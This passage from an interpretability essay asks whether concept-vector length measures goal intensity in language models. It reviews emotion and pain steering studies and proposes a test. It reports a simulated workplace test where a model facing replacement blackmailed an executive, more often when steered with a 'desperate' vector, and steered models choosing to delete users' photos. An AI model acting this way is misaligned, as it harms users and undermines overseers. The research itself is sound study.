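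But removing two directions of the same length can change an activation by different amounts. An activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, but it may have a much larger one along a concept direction. Removing the concept direction could then do more damage simply because it changes the activation more.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, dealt with this by matching the size of the change. They computed vectors for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen2.5 models. A probe that used only the activations' projections onto these vectors could tell positive from negative tweets with 88.7 per cent accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7 per cent in the larger one. The eight vectors span seven dimensions, so for each text they first removed a random seven-dimensional part of the activations. They then removed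 just enough of the emotion part to change the activations by the same amount, and asked the model itself to classify the text.

On tweets, removing emotion lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random dimensions did. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. So although sentiment was easy to read from the emotion vectors, removing part of them affected the model's answers little more than removing random dimensions did.

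Despite this result, the model may still rely substantially on the seven emotion dimensions. Seven random dimensions out of the smaller model's 896 contain, on average, 0.8 per cent of an activation's squared length. If the emotion part is larger than that, the matched removal left much of it in place. Matching the size of the change makes the comparison fairer, but the experiment then measures sensitivity to a small change rather than total reliance. The model could also have used sentiment information outside the seven dimensions.

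It also matters whether the answers after removal come from the model itself or from a separate classifier. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction for positive versus negative emotion lowered sentiment accuracy in three language models. The answers came from a classifier trained on the unaltered activations, so the experiment shows that the classifier relied on the direction, but the models themselves may not have.

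### Removal, sensitivity and natural range

Removing a component shows what the model loses without it. Ranking components by this loss can give a different order from ranking them by effect per unit of push or by effect per standard deviation, which also depends on how much a component normally varies. These made-up directions, in a network with a linear response, show how the three measures can disagree.

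| Direction | Usual projection | Standard deviation across texts | Effect per unit | Effect of removal | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.005 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

Removing A does the most damage, but A is nearly constant, so it explains almost none of the differences between responses. The network is most sensitive to C, but C hardly ever occurs. B explains the most variation in the network's output from text to text.

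In a real network the effects are not linear, and both removal and pushing can underestimate how much the model uses information that it also has elsewhere. Pushing can fail even on a component that responds very selectively to a concept. When Wu and colleagues forced the single neurons most selective for a concept to stay active, the text got worse and the concept did not appear.

### Movement along a fixed direction

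The most promising way to connect a magnitude with a trait is to choose one direction and measure how far activations move along it. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors took this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a written description of a trait, automatically produces two contrasting groups of activations, and takes the difference between their means as the vector. The researchers then fine-tuned models on different datasets and found that larger shifts in activations along the vector went with stronger expression of the trait.

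This is better evidence than a comparison of vector lengths because, as with the projections for reasoning length, the direction and the unit stay the same and the outcome is measured from behaviour. The shift has to come from activations recorded before the model replies, because those recorded during a hostile reply will reflect the hostile words, whatever caused the model to produce them. A model that expresses a trait in conversation also may not pursue it when it could lose something by doing so.

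In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such directions affect choices. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions that account for half the variance in emotionally neutral text.

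The first test was whether projections follow the meaning of a situation. In one prompt, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol. When the dose rose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the projection onto "terrified" rose in later layers but showed no clear difference in early ones. Emotional vocabulary is a poor explanation for this rise, since only the number changed between prompts. A longer "terrified" vector would not have made the test more convincing, because the evidence is the change in projection along a fixed direction.

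The researchers gave the model every ordered pair of 64 activities, 4,032 in all, and asked which it would prefer. They used its answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, a rating based on wins and losses like those in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Projections onto the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and projections onto the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

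The researchers then steered the tokens that described half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time against an alternative would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector correlated at 0.85 with that emotion's original correlation with preference.

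The agreement is impressive, but the 35 tests are not fully independent because many emotion vectors share a positive-to-negative direction. Steering the description of an activity may also change how the model interprets the activity. If steering makes a neutral task seem hostile, the model can reject it without any change in its preferences.

A simulated workplace gave stronger evidence about behaviour. An earlier version of the model played an assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the activation norm raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0. Adding the "angry" vector raised the rate only up to a point. At higher strengths, the model exposed the affair to the whole company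 and lost its leverage, so blackmail fell even as the model's behaviour became more extreme.

These experiments show that emotion directions can influence important choices, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model can retrieve earlier ones through attention. A goal might similarly guide a long task while its direction is active at only a few tokens, in which case a vector averaged over the whole task would be short.

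### Costly choices without a consistent aim

A concept can also influence a choice in which the model gives something up without being a goal. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 models that separates pain from related concepts such as fear. They then steered models along this direction while the models chose between two buttons. The table gives the results for a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has internal states. The random directions in the table had the same length as the pain vector.

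| Button the model chose | Alternative | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's family photos | A switch that does nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights | Turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 88% |
| Relieve its own pain at no cost | A switch that does nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |

If the model were trying to escape pain, steering should have made it choose the free relief button more often, but steering had the opposite effect. The model also chose the harmful button, which deleted the photos, less often when it promised relief (55 per cent of trials) than when it did not (75 per cent).

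Harm doesn't seem to have been the model's goal, either. The researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52 per cent of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both times, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Steering seems to have pushed it towards naming the harmful button, whichever question it was asked.

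The direction was also active without steering when users insulted or manipulated the model, but after 140 such conversations the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. One possible reason is that steering changed the activations much more than the conversations did. This experiment used a steering coefficient of 1, which in the paper's other steering experiments adds a vector about 60 per cent as long as the activation. The effect was also sensitive to steering strength. At half this strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times this strength, they depended on the position of the buttons.

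This direction is easy to detect, and steering along it influences choices with serious downsides in several settings. But the choices do not consistently favor any particular outcome. To count as pursuit of a goal, they should lead to the same outcome even when the wording, the order of the options and the available means change.

### Measuring how intensely a model pursues a goal

Goal intensity is easier to define by behaviour than by activations. A model pursues a goal more intensely if it keeps trying after setbacks (persistence), gives up more of other things it values (trade-offs) and uses more of its abilities (effort). Trade-offs can provide a numerical measure. If a model playing a game is as likely to be honest as not when honesty means losing 10 points, but as likely to flatter as not when flattery means losing only 3, it gives up more points for honesty than for flattery in that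 game.

Measuring effort requires separating it from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A less capable model whose towers average 16 cm, the most its abilities allow, scores 1.

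To estimate the abilities, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In one task, the model could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. When asked only to estimate a block's height, the model took several measurements. When it needed the heights to build a tower, it took fewer, and often built a worse tower than its abilities allowed. This happened in all the models tested, which were current in early 2025.

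Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Their ranking was similar across four tasks and roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The method measures only goals stated in the prompt, and persistence can be misleading because weaker models sometimes repeat an action in a loop. The method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one.

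Everitt and colleagues measured all this without concept vectors. Neither they nor the studies of emotions and pain tested whether a longer vector goes with more persistence, larger sacrifices or greater effort, so these results don't support using vector length as a measure of goal intensity.

### A test that could connect the two

Researchers could test the connection by training models to pursue a goal at different, known strengths. For example, they could fine-tune copies of one model to run a simulated greenhouse and save water. Each copy would learn to give up 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 units of crop yield to save a litre. Training ten copies at each level, with different random seeds, would produce 50 models.

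Another group of models would learn to recognise and describe water-saving plans without giving up anything to save water. This group is essential because training might lengthen a vector just by making the concept more prominent. If length increased as much in these models as in the ones that pursue the goal, length would be measuring representation of the concept rather than pursuit of the goal.

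The behavioural tests should use new settings, such as a hotel or a factory, and cover all three parts of goal intensity:

- how much the model gives up before it is equally likely to save water or not
- how many times it tries to repair a leak after earlier attempts fail
- how much of its ability it uses to find leaks, according to the goal-directedness formula.

The researchers would then compute a water-saving vector for each model from the same matched texts, at the same layer and tokens. They could compare the vectors' raw lengths, their lengths corrected for sampling error and their lengths relative to the activation norm. They should also compare the discriminability index and the projection onto a direction fixed in the original model. They should record the projections before the model decides, in situations where it could save water but the prompt doesn't mention it.

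The study would then test which measure best predicts behaviour in models that the researchers did not use to choose the layer or fit the prediction. The sample size is the number of models, regardless of how many prompts each one answers. With 50 models, the study would have slightly more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4.

An easy extra check is to rescale one model so that its activations are five times as long while its outputs stay the same. If a measure of how strongly the model pursues a goal then increases, the measure is wrong.

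Interventions would show whether the best predictor also has a causal role. If it does, small pushes along its direction, within the natural range, should gradually change how much yield the model gives up, and removing the direction should reduce the sacrifice without making the model worse at finding leaks. The researchers should also reverse the question, as in the pain study, to check that steering doesn't just draw the model to any option that mentions water.

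Even a clear success would apply only to goals that researchers had deliberately created by fine-tuning one model. Goals that arise during ordinary training may be less consistent, and nobody knows their intensity in advance. Researchers would have to measure the behaviour these goals produce, then check whether the same activation measure still predicts it.
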